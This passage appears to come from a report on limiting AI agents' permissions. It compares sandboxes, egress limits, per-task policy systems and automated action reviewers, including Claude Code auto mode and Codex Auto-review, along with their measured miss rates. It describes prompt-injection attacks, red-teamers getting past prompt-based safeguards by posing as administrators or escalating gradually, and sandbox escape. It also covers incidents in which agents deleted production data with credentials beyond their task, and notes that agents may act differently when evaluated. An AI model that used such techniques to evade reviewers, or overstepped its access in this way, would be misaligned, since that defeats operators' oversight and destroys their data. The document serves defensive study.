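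Combinations of permissions can also be spread across several agents. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, argues that reviewing permissions one by one misses these combinations. An agent without access to salary records may be able to approve someone else's access to them. Another may read messages from the public and write summaries to a folder that a more powerful agent reads.

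Parisel's model arranges a company's systems as a tree and measures how far apart two resources are. The distance is 1/2 if they share only the company, 1/8 if they belong to the same department, and 1/32 if they belong to the same team within it. The distance can be up to twice as large if the resources are sensitive. The model then identifies pairs of agents that can exchange messages, or where one can write to a place the other reads. If the distance between the resources the pair can use reaches a threshold set by the company, the model counts the second agent's permissions as part of the first agent's potential reach.

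The model is deliberately cautious, and a link in it does not prove that one agent can control another. Parisel illustrates the model with an example but does not test it on real incidents. It is more useful for finding permissions worth reviewing than for measuring risk.

### What governments and researchers advise

In joint guidance, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five other agencies take a stricter position than most companies. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They recommend expanding an agent's access and independence in phases as operators come to understand it, and reducing both after failures. Until security practices and tests mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and containment over efficiency. They also suggest considering whether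 a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may carry less risk.

This advice rests on judgement, illustrated with invented scenarios. The agencies give no failure rates, so nobody can check whether they drew the line between low-risk and other tasks in the right place. Read literally, the advice would rule out many coding agents that work on live products. But the agencies are writing partly for defence and critical infrastructure, where a rare failure can cost far more than $50,000, so the same arithmetic would justify more caution there than at an online shop.

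Support for least privilege is broader. After an international AI safety meeting in Singapore in May 2026, more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of leading AI companies and government institutes, produced a consensus on research priorities. A companion report on agents lists least privilege as the first of ten principles. Under the report's version, the deployer fits permissions to the agent's current task rather than its lasting identity. Permissions change with the task, and any increase requires explicit authorization.

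The companion report draws on company documentation, research papers, standards and regulations, and finds agreement on least privilege in Singapore, China and the United States. This agreement gives the recommendation some weight, because organisations with such different interests would be unlikely to agree on a rule that suited only one company's products. But it shows only what experts recommend, not how many losses the practice prevents, and the contributors call their findings exploratory.

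### What a restricted trial can teach

Withholding these powers keeps the deployer from learning how the agent would use them. If an agent spends three months drafting changes that developers apply, the deployer learns how well it drafts, but not what it would do with a shell or an access token it found in an unrelated file. When the restrictions end, the agent has no track record with the new powers, and the trial may only have postponed the first serious failure.

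One alternative is to give the agent every power in a simulated environment, with invented data and credentials that don't work on real systems. If the agent deletes the database there, the team can restore it in minutes. If a simulated run costs ten cents, 300,000 runs cost $30,000, which is less than one of the losses in the example. The agencies recommend testing agents in sandboxes before they reach live systems, and varying how much independence and access they have.

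However, a simulation contains only the hazards its builders thought to include. The token at PocketOS, the old state file at DataTalks.Club and the linked folders in the September deletion were quirks of individual computers, and a simulation would probably have left them out. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluations, so a clean record in simulation could make an agent look safer than it is.

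Shadow runs avoid some of these problems by using real work. The agent receives the same requests as the person who does the job and proposes actions that are never carried out. Comparing these proposals with what the person did can show the team how the agent handles real files and vague requests. But the agent never sees the results of its own actions, so the team can't observe mistakes that develop over several steps. At DataTalks.Club, a shadow run would have ended at Terraform's first plan, long before the deletion. It could still have been useful, because the size of that plan was what first alerted Grigorev.

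How deployers withhold a power also affects how much they learn from the trial. An agent with no tool for deleting storage may never try to delete any, but if it has the tool and the harness blocks the request, the log records the attempt. The agencies advise organisations to prioritise reviewing actions that a control or a person has blocked. If an agent tries to delete a live volume in its second week and the block holds, the deployer gets valuable information with almost no harm done.

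Testing the block is easier than measuring how the agent behaves. OpenAI recommends placing harmful instructions inside otherwise useful material, then following the agent's request to the affected system to confirm that the control limits the outcome. For a simple control, this may take only a few attempts. A service that correctly enforces a read-only token will reject a deletion whichever model requests it, so the test result remains useful after the model changes.

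## How a block is enforced, and where each kind fails

Many blocks are less dependable than a read-only token. Some work only if the model understands a rule, and others only if somebody foresaw how the agent would word a command.

Suppose the agent fixing the refund bug must never delete the shop's production database, which a hosting company runs on its own machines. The agent has a shell and can reach a credential that permits the deletion. It might try to delete the database because it mistakes the live database for an old test copy, or because a stranger has manipulated it with a bug report that presents the deletion as part of the fix. The table lists the layers of enforcement roughly from weakest to strongest, and treats each as the only protection in place.

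| Layer | What enforces it | Does it stop a mistaken model? | Does it stop a manipulated model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The agent's own model | Only if the model recognises that the rule applies | Unreliably |
| Second model that judges actions | Another model | Only if it can tell which database is live | Sometimes, but the same text may mislead it |
| List of allowed or forbidden commands | The harness | If the list covers the command the agent happens to use | Rarely, if an allowed program can run other code |
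| Omission of the tool | The harness | Yes, if no other tool can reach the database | Same |
| Limits on files and processes | The operating system or a virtual machine | Only if they put the credential out of reach | Same |
| Default-deny network egress | A firewall or proxy outside the agent's environment | Yes, unless the task needs the hosting company's address | Same |
| Refusal by the target service | The database or the hosting company | Yes, if no credential within reach permits deletion | Same |

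The last four layers work equally well in both cases, because they restrict what the agent can do or reach whatever its reasons.

### Instructions and second models

A prompt that forbids deleting production data relies on the agent's own model to enforce the rule. If the agent mistakes the live database for a test copy, it can delete the data without recognising that the rule applies. If a stranger has used a bug report to manipulate the agent, the model may follow the report instead of the rule.

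*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences of this kind on ASB, a benchmark that hides attackers' instructions in material an agent reads. One marked off the user's request and told the model to carry out only that. Another repeated the user's task after each tool result, and a third told the model to ignore all commands except the user's. None effectively reduced successful attacks.

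A second model that checks each proposed action may catch the first model's mistakes, but to catch this one it needs information about which database is live, and the command may not show that. Some defences instead use a small model to screen what the agent reads for hidden instructions. Shi and colleagues tested three of these detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office work, and found high rates of both missed attacks and false alarms.

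### NVIDIA's red-team assessment

In September 2026 NVIDIA's AI Red Team, a group that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, described what it had learned from six months of testing agents. These ranged from simple coding tools to assistants that run all the time, and most of them took requests through a chat. The agents that proved exploitable typically shared the same failures:

- **No control over who could use the agent.** Several agents held individual users' credentials but answered anyone with access to the internal network.
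- **Tools that could run arbitrary code.**
- **No limits on outbound connections.**
- **Secrets stored in plain text** where the agent could read them.

The testers most often met a safeguard that was just a prompt telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model as a judge. They got past such safeguards on multiple systems by posing as administrators, working up to a forbidden request over a long conversation, or hiding a harmful effect inside routine work. They concluded that defences enforced by a model, especially those based on prompts, are "routinely subverted", and that controls must be enforced outside the model.

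The team therefore ranks restricting who can talk to the agent as the first control, followed by a sandbox for running commands and default-deny network egress. It ranks using a recent model last. The team advises avoiding command-line tools wherever possible because it considers arbitrary code execution the most damaging risk in an agent that outsiders can reach.

NVIDIA publishes no success rates and doesn't say how many agents it tested or how many resisted the attacks. The four failures come from agents the testers managed to exploit, so they don't show how common such failures are. The testers were also experts who could talk to most of the agents directly and keep trying, while a stranger who can only file a bug report gets fewer attempts and may never see the result. The company recommends its own sandbox, OpenShell, but also names Docker and virtual machines as alternatives. The finding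 about prompts is the best supported, because Shi and colleagues reached a similar one by measurement.

### Command lists

A harness can check each command against a list before running it. A list of forbidden commands might include the hosting company's command for deleting a database. This would stop a mistaken agent from running that command, but the agent could still delete the database through a web request or a short script unless the list covered those too.

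A list of allowed commands is safer because it blocks anything its author didn't think of. But a coding agent's list usually has to include the programs that run tests and install packages, and both can run code that isn't on the list. NVIDIA therefore says such lists offer limited defence against manipulation. It still recommends a strict one for agents that need a command line, provided the commands run in an isolated environment. The list is much more useful for an agent with a narrow job. If an agent only resizes images, the list can contain a single program that can't start another.

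### Omitting the tool

If the harness gives the agent no tool for deleting databases, the model can't call one by mistake. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) argues that a dangerous tool is a risk as soon as the model can see it, because a planted instruction, an invented plan or a single misstep is then enough to make the model call it.

Models choose more powerful tools than they need, even without an attacker. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 agents in 544 scenarios where a less privileged tool would have been enough. Six of the agents chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 per cent of cases. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reports that, in the ToolPrivBench benchmark, this happened more often after a temporary failure. An agent may therefore try a broader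 tool after a narrow one times out just once.

Leaving a tool out fails when the agent has another tool that can do the same thing, as a shell often can. It also doesn't work when the agent needs the tool for part of its job. An agent that has to delete test databases after each run, for example, needs the deletion tool, so something has to check which database each call names. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, argues that common kits for building agents treat access to a tool, by default, as permission for whatever the agent does with it.

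A harness can also supply a tool only for the step that needs it. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that adds up a cost and then emails the result. During the calculation the agent has only a calculator, so text it reads at that point can't make it send an email.

### Sandboxes

An operating system sandbox can confine the agent to certain folders and limit what it may do. The same limits apply to any program the agent starts, including scripts and tests, so enforcement doesn't depend on predicting what a command will do. A sandbox that excluded the developer's home folder would have prevented most of the accidental deletions of personal files.

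It gives less protection to the shop's database, which is on another company's machine. The agent would delete the database by sending a message out of the sandbox, so file limits help only if they keep the agent from reading the credential. NVIDIA's testers often found credentials in the environment where the agent ran, even in the saved command history.

A sandbox can also fail if the agent finds a way around it. NVIDIA advises hardening the sandbox against escape and making sure the agent can't edit the sandbox's configuration. It also warns against sharing a writable folder with the host if a program outside the sandbox later runs files from that folder.

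### Network egress

Under default-deny egress, a firewall or proxy blocks every outbound connection except those to listed addresses. If the hosting company's address isn't on the list, a request to delete the database won't reach the company, whether it comes from a dedicated tool, a script or a package the agent has just installed.

NVIDIA's testers report that egress limits slowed their attacks and made them less reliable, because without a direct connection to the machine they had to do everything by persuading the agent. But the limits didn't cover the chat itself, so the testers could still get an agent to show them credentials in its replies.

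The list also protects less once the task needs the hosting company's address. If the agent has to read the database's logs there, a rule that checks only the address will also let a deletion request through. A more precise control has to examine the request. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox for browser agents that does this. A rule about mouse clicks would be meaningless because a click's effect depends on the page, but the web request that follows shows what the click did. The drawback is that ceLLMate relies on information from the websites' developers.

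Sandboxes and egress limits work best alongside rules for individual actions, a combination that *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) recommends. The paper rates both sandboxing and human approval high for security, but sandboxing leaves the agent more autonomy and causes less delay. These ratings are qualitative and not based on measurements.

### Refusal by the target service

The hosting company's server is the last thing that can stop the deletion. It receives the actual request, however the agent produced it. If the agent's account has no right to delete databases, the server refuses, even if the agent used a clever script or a bug report persuaded it to try.

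This protection depends on how carefully somebody set up the account. Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warns that an agent without its own managed identity and narrow role may be able to change data beyond its intended permissions. The protection also fails if the agent finds a stronger credential, as the agent at PocketOS did. And an account that can't delete the database but can change its records might still empty every table.

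Even a well-configured service can't distinguish the permitted actions the user wants from those they don't, partly because scopes are coarse. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a typical scope can allow an agent to transfer money, but can't limit it to transferring $100 to Bob. A newer standard allows a scope to include such details, but each call then needs its own permission, which is close to asking the user to confirm every step. A credential broker with a suitable policy can make the same check before the request leaves, but somebody has to write the policy.

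### Systems that narrow permissions for each task

Deployers usually configure the layers above without knowing what a user will ask for. Researchers have built several systems that instead adjust an agent's permissions to the task, and results for four of them follow.

| System | Successful attacks | Effect on ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | AgentDojo: from 39.9% to 1.0%; ASB: from 70.3% to 3.9% | Task success roughly unchanged, according to its developers |
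| MiniScope | Not measured | 1–6% more delay; users had to confirm permissions in 18–60% of simulated cases |
| AgenTRIM | Lowest rate in its developers' main comparison on AgentDojo | More tasks completed than by the unprotected agent |
| SEAgent | AgentDojo: from 39.14% to 0% | On another benchmark, 0–5.13% wrongful refusals; correct tool use fell from 72.97% to 68.29% in one set-up |

The developers of each system ran these tests themselves, with different models and settings, so small differences between the rows mean little.

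#### Progent

Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. A language model writes the first rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. A conventional program then works out whether each change would permit anything new. Changes that only narrow the rules take effect at once, while changes that widen them need approval.

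In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in a particular email. Progent's rules at first allow only a search for that email. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account, so the agent needs approval to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the account, the rules allow it to post only to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule lets the agent send email, so Progent blocks the call.

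To imitate a careless user, the system approved every request to widen the rules in the main tests. The low attack rates therefore came from the rules that the model wrote, not from the approval step. With human review, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded, but the experiment assumed that the reviewer would always reject a malicious recipient. Only 6 per cent of changes needed approval, so the reviewer would have fairly little work.

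*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's result could lead Progent to relax its own rules. Shi and colleagues report that attacks aimed at this weakness raised the success rate only slightly, even with automatic approval. Most of the attacks that still succeeded on ASB used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools.

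#### MiniScope

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) bases its rules on the permissions that services such as Gmail and Slack already define for outside applications, so a model doesn't have to write them. The agent submits a plan, and a solver finds the set of permissions that covers it with the lowest total weight, with broader permissions weighted more heavily. The user can refuse these permissions or allow them once, for the session or always. If a planted instruction adds a deletion to a plan for answering an email, the user sees an unexpected request for permission to delete mail.

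For comparison, Zhu and colleagues asked language models to choose the permissions. Commercial models scored 70 to 83 per cent for finding the minimum, and open-source models scored 20 to 34 per cent. The solver also identified six real connectors that asked for more access than they needed. The study's requests were synthetic.

MiniScope doesn't check how an agent uses a permission it already has. If the user allowed the agent to delete databases so it could remove test copies, MiniScope would let it delete the live one too.

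#### AgenTRIM

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) divides tools into low-risk ones, which mostly read data, and high-risk ones, which make lasting changes. The agent keeps all its low-risk tools while it gathers information. When it proposes a high-risk call, the system makes only that tool available and has a second model decide whether to approve the call. The second model receives a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning.

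AgenTRIM makes a high-risk tool available when the agent requests it, so a manipulated agent that requests the deletion tool gets past the first check. Protecting the production database then depends on the judge refusing. The judge's summary draws partly on what earlier tools returned, which could include the stranger's text. The low attack rate shows that the judge worked well against AgentDojo's attacks, but it is a model and can still be wrong.

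Betser and colleagues also compared AgenTRIM with Progent, using results from Progent's own paper, and reported a clear loss of task success with Progent. Progent's developers say it preserves task success, so the effect is in dispute.

#### SEAgent

SEAgent, the mandatory access control framework that Ji and colleagues published in January 2026, tracks where information comes from. Mandatory access control means that fixed rules decide what is allowed, regardless of what the program tries to do. A language model first labels every tool by its sensitivity and by whether its results are trustworthy, and people check the labels. One rule then blocks any moderately or highly sensitive change that follows an untrusted result from outside.

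SEAgent would stop the manipulated agent from deleting the database because the agent had read a stranger's bug report. A mistaken agent that had read nothing from outside could still delete it, since SEAgent allows any action that no rule forbids. Ji and colleagues assume that agents exceed their task only when an attacker prompts them to, but the deletions at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club contradict this.

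The rule could also block useful work. Submitting the refund fix is also a change that follows a stranger's report, so SEAgent might refuse it, depending on the label. The zero attack rate comes from AgentDojo, but Ji and colleagues measured wrongful refusals on a separate set of tasks, API-Bank. SEAgent made only two wrongful refusals there, both after the agent had consulted Wikipedia. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent those refusals but also let through anything a stranger had written there.

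With SEAgent's memory component, correct tool use fell from 74.39 to 50.00 per cent on tasks with two tools, but rose slightly on tasks with one tool and from 66.67 to 77.78 per cent on tasks with three or more. The average of 68.29 per cent does not show these differences.

### Why a correct policy is hard to write

All of these systems depend on correct rules or labels, and an open-ended task may not contain enough information to write them. Suppose somebody reads the refund bug report and lets the agent edit the refund code. The agent then finds that the fault is in a tax library that three other services also use, so it needs wider permission. But it learned this from the same repository where an attacker could have planted a false reason to ask. The Progent paper describes this overlap between real needs and malicious requests as one of the central difficulties.

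One response is to set the agent's permissions before it reads anything untrustworthy. CapScope, the system in *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), predicts what a coding task will need and limits permissions before the agent sees the repository, so hostile text there can't raise the limit. But the agent can't finish the task if CapScope predicts too little, and predicting too much leaves extra permissions that a manipulated agent could use to do damage.

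Del Rosario and colleagues recommend fixing the plan in advance, so that nothing the agent reads can add a step. They acknowledge that hostile text can still corrupt the data passed between steps, and want a person to approve any write to a production database. Ji and colleagues demonstrated the problem in CaMeL, a system that works this way. A homeowner asked an agent to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker's text in the message supplied a different ID, so the agent followed the approved plan but gave access to the wrong person.

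Having a better model write the permission policy may not be enough. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Telling a model to be stricter might reduce the excess permissions, but it wouldn't add the missing ones.

There may not be a single smallest set of permissions. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations that Zhu and colleagues examined are available through more than one route in the permission hierarchy. One set might let the agent read everything in one calendar, while another might let it read only the times of events, but in all calendars. Neither set contains the other, so someone has to decide which is less dangerous. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses a formula to make such choices but doesn't discuss whether its answer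 is the only one. By default, the formula counts how many operations a permission allows, so a harmless operation counts as much as a destructive one.

The rule against deleting the production database avoids most of these difficulties because it is the same whatever bug the agent is fixing. A deployer can write it once, in the database account's permissions, without predicting what any task will need. Per-task systems are better suited to the remaining decisions, where a mistake stalls a job or leads to an edit that somebody can reverse.

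## How access is widened after launch

Developers change most limits on a new agent after launch. If a limit slows users down, the developer has a reason to lift it or replace it with a control that interrupts them less. OpenAI did both with a browser agent it launched in 2025.

### From ChatGPT Atlas to ChatGPT Work

On 21 October 2025 OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser for the Mac with ChatGPT built in. In agent mode, ChatGPT could move around websites and do jobs such as filling a shopping basket. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas* (2025), the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or reach other apps or the computer's files. It also could not access saved passwords or autofill data, according to OpenAI help text that Willison reproduced on launch day in *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*.

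The agent could still act on sites where the user had signed in, though users could also run it logged out. On sensitive sites, such as a bank's, it paused to make sure the user was watching. OpenAI reported thousands of hours of attack testing and warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack. The hours of testing don't measure how often an attack would succeed. Willison thought the main defence seemed to be the user watching the agent carefully all the time.

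Atlas kept these limits almost until it was discontinued. In June 2026, *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas* still listed the bans on code, downloads, extensions, apps and files. In July, OpenAI announced that Atlas would stop working on 9 August, and promised in *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* that its successor would support downloads and account login. OpenAI therefore seems to have relaxed the limits by moving users to another product rather than by gradually loosening them in Atlas.

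That successor is ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks. It runs in the cloud when used on the web or a phone, and can also run on the user's own computer through the ChatGPT desktop app. The comparison below draws on OpenAI's help pages, including *ChatGPT Work and Codex* and *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*.

| What the Atlas agent could not do | What the successor allows | What happened to the limit |
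|---|---|---|
| Download files | The agent can start downloads, and may ask before saving a file | Lifted |
| Reach other apps | The agent can operate desktop apps that the user has allowed | Replaced by permission for each app |
| Reach the computer's files | The agent can use local files with permission, but only through the desktop app | Replaced by user permission |
| Run code in the browser | The desktop app can run commands on the computer, by default within one workspace | Replaced by a boundary around a broader power |
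| Install extensions | The built-in browser supports extensions | Unclear, because OpenAI does not say whether the agent can install them |
| Use saved passwords or autofill | The built-in browser supports both, and the cloud browser has a separate sign-in form | Unclear on the desktop, replaced by a safer route in the cloud |

A user who allows the agent to use an app may also be allowing system changes, since OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* gives changing an app's settings as an example of what the agent can do. The agent can also work in the user's ordinary Chrome browser, where it can use sites the user has already signed in to. An organisation's administrators can switch on local and cloud work separately.

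#### Signing in without showing the model a password

The cloud browser, which runs on OpenAI's machines, changed fastest. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* ruled out credentials, sign-in and payments, and tasks stopped if they needed any of these. Notebookcheck reported that OpenAI added sign-in on 25 August.

MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* describes how the browser handles logins. When a task needs a login, a second model checks the request and the destination for signs of phishing. The agent pauses while the user types a username and password into a secure form. These go straight to the cloud browser without passing through the model, and the agent resumes once the user has signed in. OpenAI says it does not store the password but does keep the cookies that prove the user has signed in.

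As with a credential broker, the model never receives the password, but a planted instruction could still lead the agent to misuse the account. The cookies stay on OpenAI's computer, and the agent can use the session until the user clears the cookies or the site ends the session. A MacStories reviewer signed in to two sites on an iPhone and found that the agent could also use those sessions from a Mac.

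To reduce the risk of misuse, the agent asks by default before it uses a website, and consequential actions need separate confirmation. Users can instead let ChatGPT check sites and approve them itself, or always allow every site, which OpenAI discourages. The feature was unreliable at launch. MacStories could not get it to work in Safari on a Mac, and some sites' security measures blocked the login.

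OpenAI's retirement notice says that the new browser builds on lessons from Atlas, but does not say what they were. Neither the notice nor the new browser's help pages give a failure rate, compare the two products or explain why downloads had become acceptable. OpenAI may have tested all this internally, but a customer deciding whether to allow the new powers can rely only on a description of the safeguards.

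### Codex got a shell before it got the internet

OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex on 16 May 2025. The agent could run shell commands from the first day, but only in a temporary container. OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) explains that the container had no internet access during a task. Without that connection, commands could not affect other machines.

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025) gives the reasons for withholding network access. Without it, a user could not use the agent to attack websites, and an outsider who hijacked the agent could not make it send code out. Mistakes would also do less damage. OpenAI warned that an agent with network access might accidentally destroy data in a remote database, and that one running on a user's own computer might delete files or misconfigure the machine. Users reported both kinds of deletion in 2026.

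On 3 June, 18 days after launch, OpenAI let users turn internet access on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Codex Agent Codes, Fixes Bugs, and Writes Tests for 'Legitimate Tasks'* reports that only Plus, Pro and Team users could do so. OpenAI gave no new test results in its update note. The system card reports that the model ignored 98 per cent of planted instructions, but its examples are mild, such as stopping the task early or printing a particular word. OpenAI had called the lack of internet access a critical layer of defence in case the model followed a planted instruction. The 98 per cent score was therefore weak evidence that turning access on was safe.

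OpenAI still keeps the agent's internet access off by default, according to its *Agent internet access*, and lets users control it separately for each environment. Users can restrict the agent to listed domains and to types of request that normally only fetch information. In organisations, an administrator must first allow internet access.

Many tasks need the internet only at the beginning, so Codex installs packages in a setup phase with full internet access before the agent takes over. As of March 2026, OpenAI also removed any stored secrets before the agent started, so they were available only during setup. The agent fixing the refund bug could have its test library ready without ever being online. It would get stuck only if it found partway through the task that it needed another library.

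Users who open the connection have to choose their list of allowed sites carefully, because OpenAI's preset list of common sources includes GitHub, where strangers can publish text that the agent might read. An agent limited to fetching pages can still send data out, since the web address it requests can contain data.

On a user's own computer, Codex also starts without network access and can write only in its workspace. OpenAI now offers three permission modes. The first asks the user before the agent goes beyond these limits, the second keeps the same limits but sends the requests to an automated reviewer called Auto-review, and the third, Full Access, removes the limits. OpenAI recommends starting with the first for most tasks, and desktop users must enable the other two in the settings before selecting them. Under Auto-review, requests to use a new desktop app still go to the user.

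### Claude Code's prompts, sandbox and reviewer

At launch, Claude Code ran on the developer's computer and could read files, but it had to ask before editing anything or running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) says this can lead to "approval fatigue", in which users see so many prompts that they stop paying attention to them.

In October 2025 Anthropic added a sandbox in which commands could run without asking the user for permission, as long as they stayed within permitted folders and connected only to approved servers. Permission prompts fell by 84 per cent in Anthropic's own use. The company calls this reduction safe but gives no count of harmful actions before and after, so the case for its safety rests on the remaining limits on folders and servers.

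A cloud version released the same day sends the agent's code to GitHub through a credential broker, which checks that the code is going to the permitted branch. This gives the agent a safer substitute for the withheld access rather than granting that access outright.

In 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which an automated reviewer, called a classifier, decides whether an action may go ahead. It began as a research preview for Team plan customers, and Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended using it only in isolated environments. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Anthropic, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026). Anthropic said in a 22 October update that most Claude apps on those plans would get the same default the following week. Enterprise customers still had to opt in, to give their administrators time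 to review the change.

### How carefully people approve actions

The main argument for replacing permission prompts is that people approve almost all of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of prompts. By August 2026, the company put the figure at 97 per cent.

Most commands are harmless, so even a perfect reviewer would accept nearly all of them, and a high acceptance rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic says users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude proposes and 3 per cent of its requests to take an action. That suggests they look harder at plans, but they may also reject a safe plan because it is a poor way to do the job.

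A controlled experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed.

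The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17 per cent early in the session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate did not change.

The testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, which probably made them less careful than a developer whose home folder was in danger. The study is therefore better evidence that attention fades than that developers miss 86 per cent of dangerous commands in their own projects. Still, real developers would have to be several times more careful than the testers to match the reviewer.

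### What automated reviewers miss

The reviewer in auto mode sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into approving something. It also removes the results of earlier tool calls because they might contain an outsider's instructions. A separate check scans those results and warns the agent about suspicious text.

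The reviewer works in two stages. The first quickly allows or flags each action, and leans towards flagging. The second, slower stage reasons about each flagged action and decides whether to block it. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
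| Harmless actions wrongly blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unauthorised actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |

With the second stage, the reviewer blocks far fewer harmless actions but misses more dangerous ones. Anthropic accepted this trade-off because the first stage alone would have blocked about one harmless action in 12, making long tasks very difficult. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who tells an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

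The 17 per cent comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate for similar cases could plausibly be between 9 and 30 per cent. Other tests gave very different rates.

| Reviewer | What it had to catch | Cases | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, early version | Invented attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Dangerous commands in the study with paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
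| Auto mode, August 2026 | Attacks devised by Apollo Research | Not given | 7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Invented cases of an agent exceeding its task | Not given | 9.7% |
| Auto mode | Deliberately ambiguous infrastructure tasks | 128 | 81% |

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted attacks into records of real coding work and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting. Apollo then checked whether the improvement was real by testing the reviewer on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2 per cent of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, misses fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

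The last row comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a report on an outside stress test. The test concentrated on cases where it was unclear what the user had permitted, so its result doesn't estimate the miss rate in ordinary work. But many of the risky changes in the test bypassed the reviewer because they were edits to files inside the project. Claude Code lets the agent make such edits without consulting the reviewer, since developers can inspect and reverse them.

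#### Auto-review in Codex

OpenAI released its own reviewer, Auto-review, in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how it works, using 10,000 actions from inside the company. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. In manual mode, each of the other 720 would have interrupted someone. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused 7. After four refusals the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

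Auto-review refused 0.9 per cent of the requests that users had approved. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because people approve requests so readily. The 0.9 per cent covers only requests to leave the sandbox, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 0.4 per cent. Auto-review refused about 0.07 per cent of all the agent's actions.

Trębacz and colleagues report that Auto-review caught 99.3 per cent of invented prompt injections that aimed to run an outsider's code, steal secrets or upload data. When they included attempts to delete or tamper with data, the rate fell to 90.2 per cent. They say most of the extra misses were too minor to block and researchers often agreed with Auto-review. They may be right, but the score depends heavily on which actions the evaluator thinks should be blocked. In other tests, attackers misled Auto-review into approving commands, and OpenAI does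 not expect this kind of system to provide guarantees.

#### A head-to-head test

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two products in July 2026. The testers ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83 per cent succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03 per cent with Full Access.

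The zero result is weaker evidence for Anthropic's reviewer than it looks, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack themselves. Even with permission checks switched off, only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded, which left the reviewer very little to catch. The OpenAI result is better evidence that a reviewer helps, but Auto-review also keeps the sandbox that Full Access removes, and the test can't separate the two effects. The test also ran 72 scenarios ten times each, which gives much less variety than 720 different attacks.

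This is the closest thing to a published failure rate for the kind of browsing that replaced Atlas, but the testers didn't test ChatGPT Work itself. They used their own browser tools and left out the safeguards in OpenAI's browser products. OpenAI had also updated Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

#### What a miss rate means in use

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 proposes something harmful, and the reviewer misses 20 per cent of these proposals. The chance that a run causes harm is then:

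1/10,000 × 0.20 = 1/50,000

At 200 runs a day, the deployer would expect one harmful run every 250 days, or 1 in 50,000, instead of one every 50 days. With a person who caught only 13.6 per cent of the proposals, about 1 run in 11,600 would be harmful, so the reviewer is clearly better. But for the irreversible $50,000 loss in the earlier break-even example, 1 in 50,000 is still twice the rate the deployer should accept.

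The calculation assumes that the deployer runs the agent as often as before. An agent that no longer stops for approval is more convenient, so people may use it more. If they use it five times as much, harm is as frequent as it was without a reviewer.

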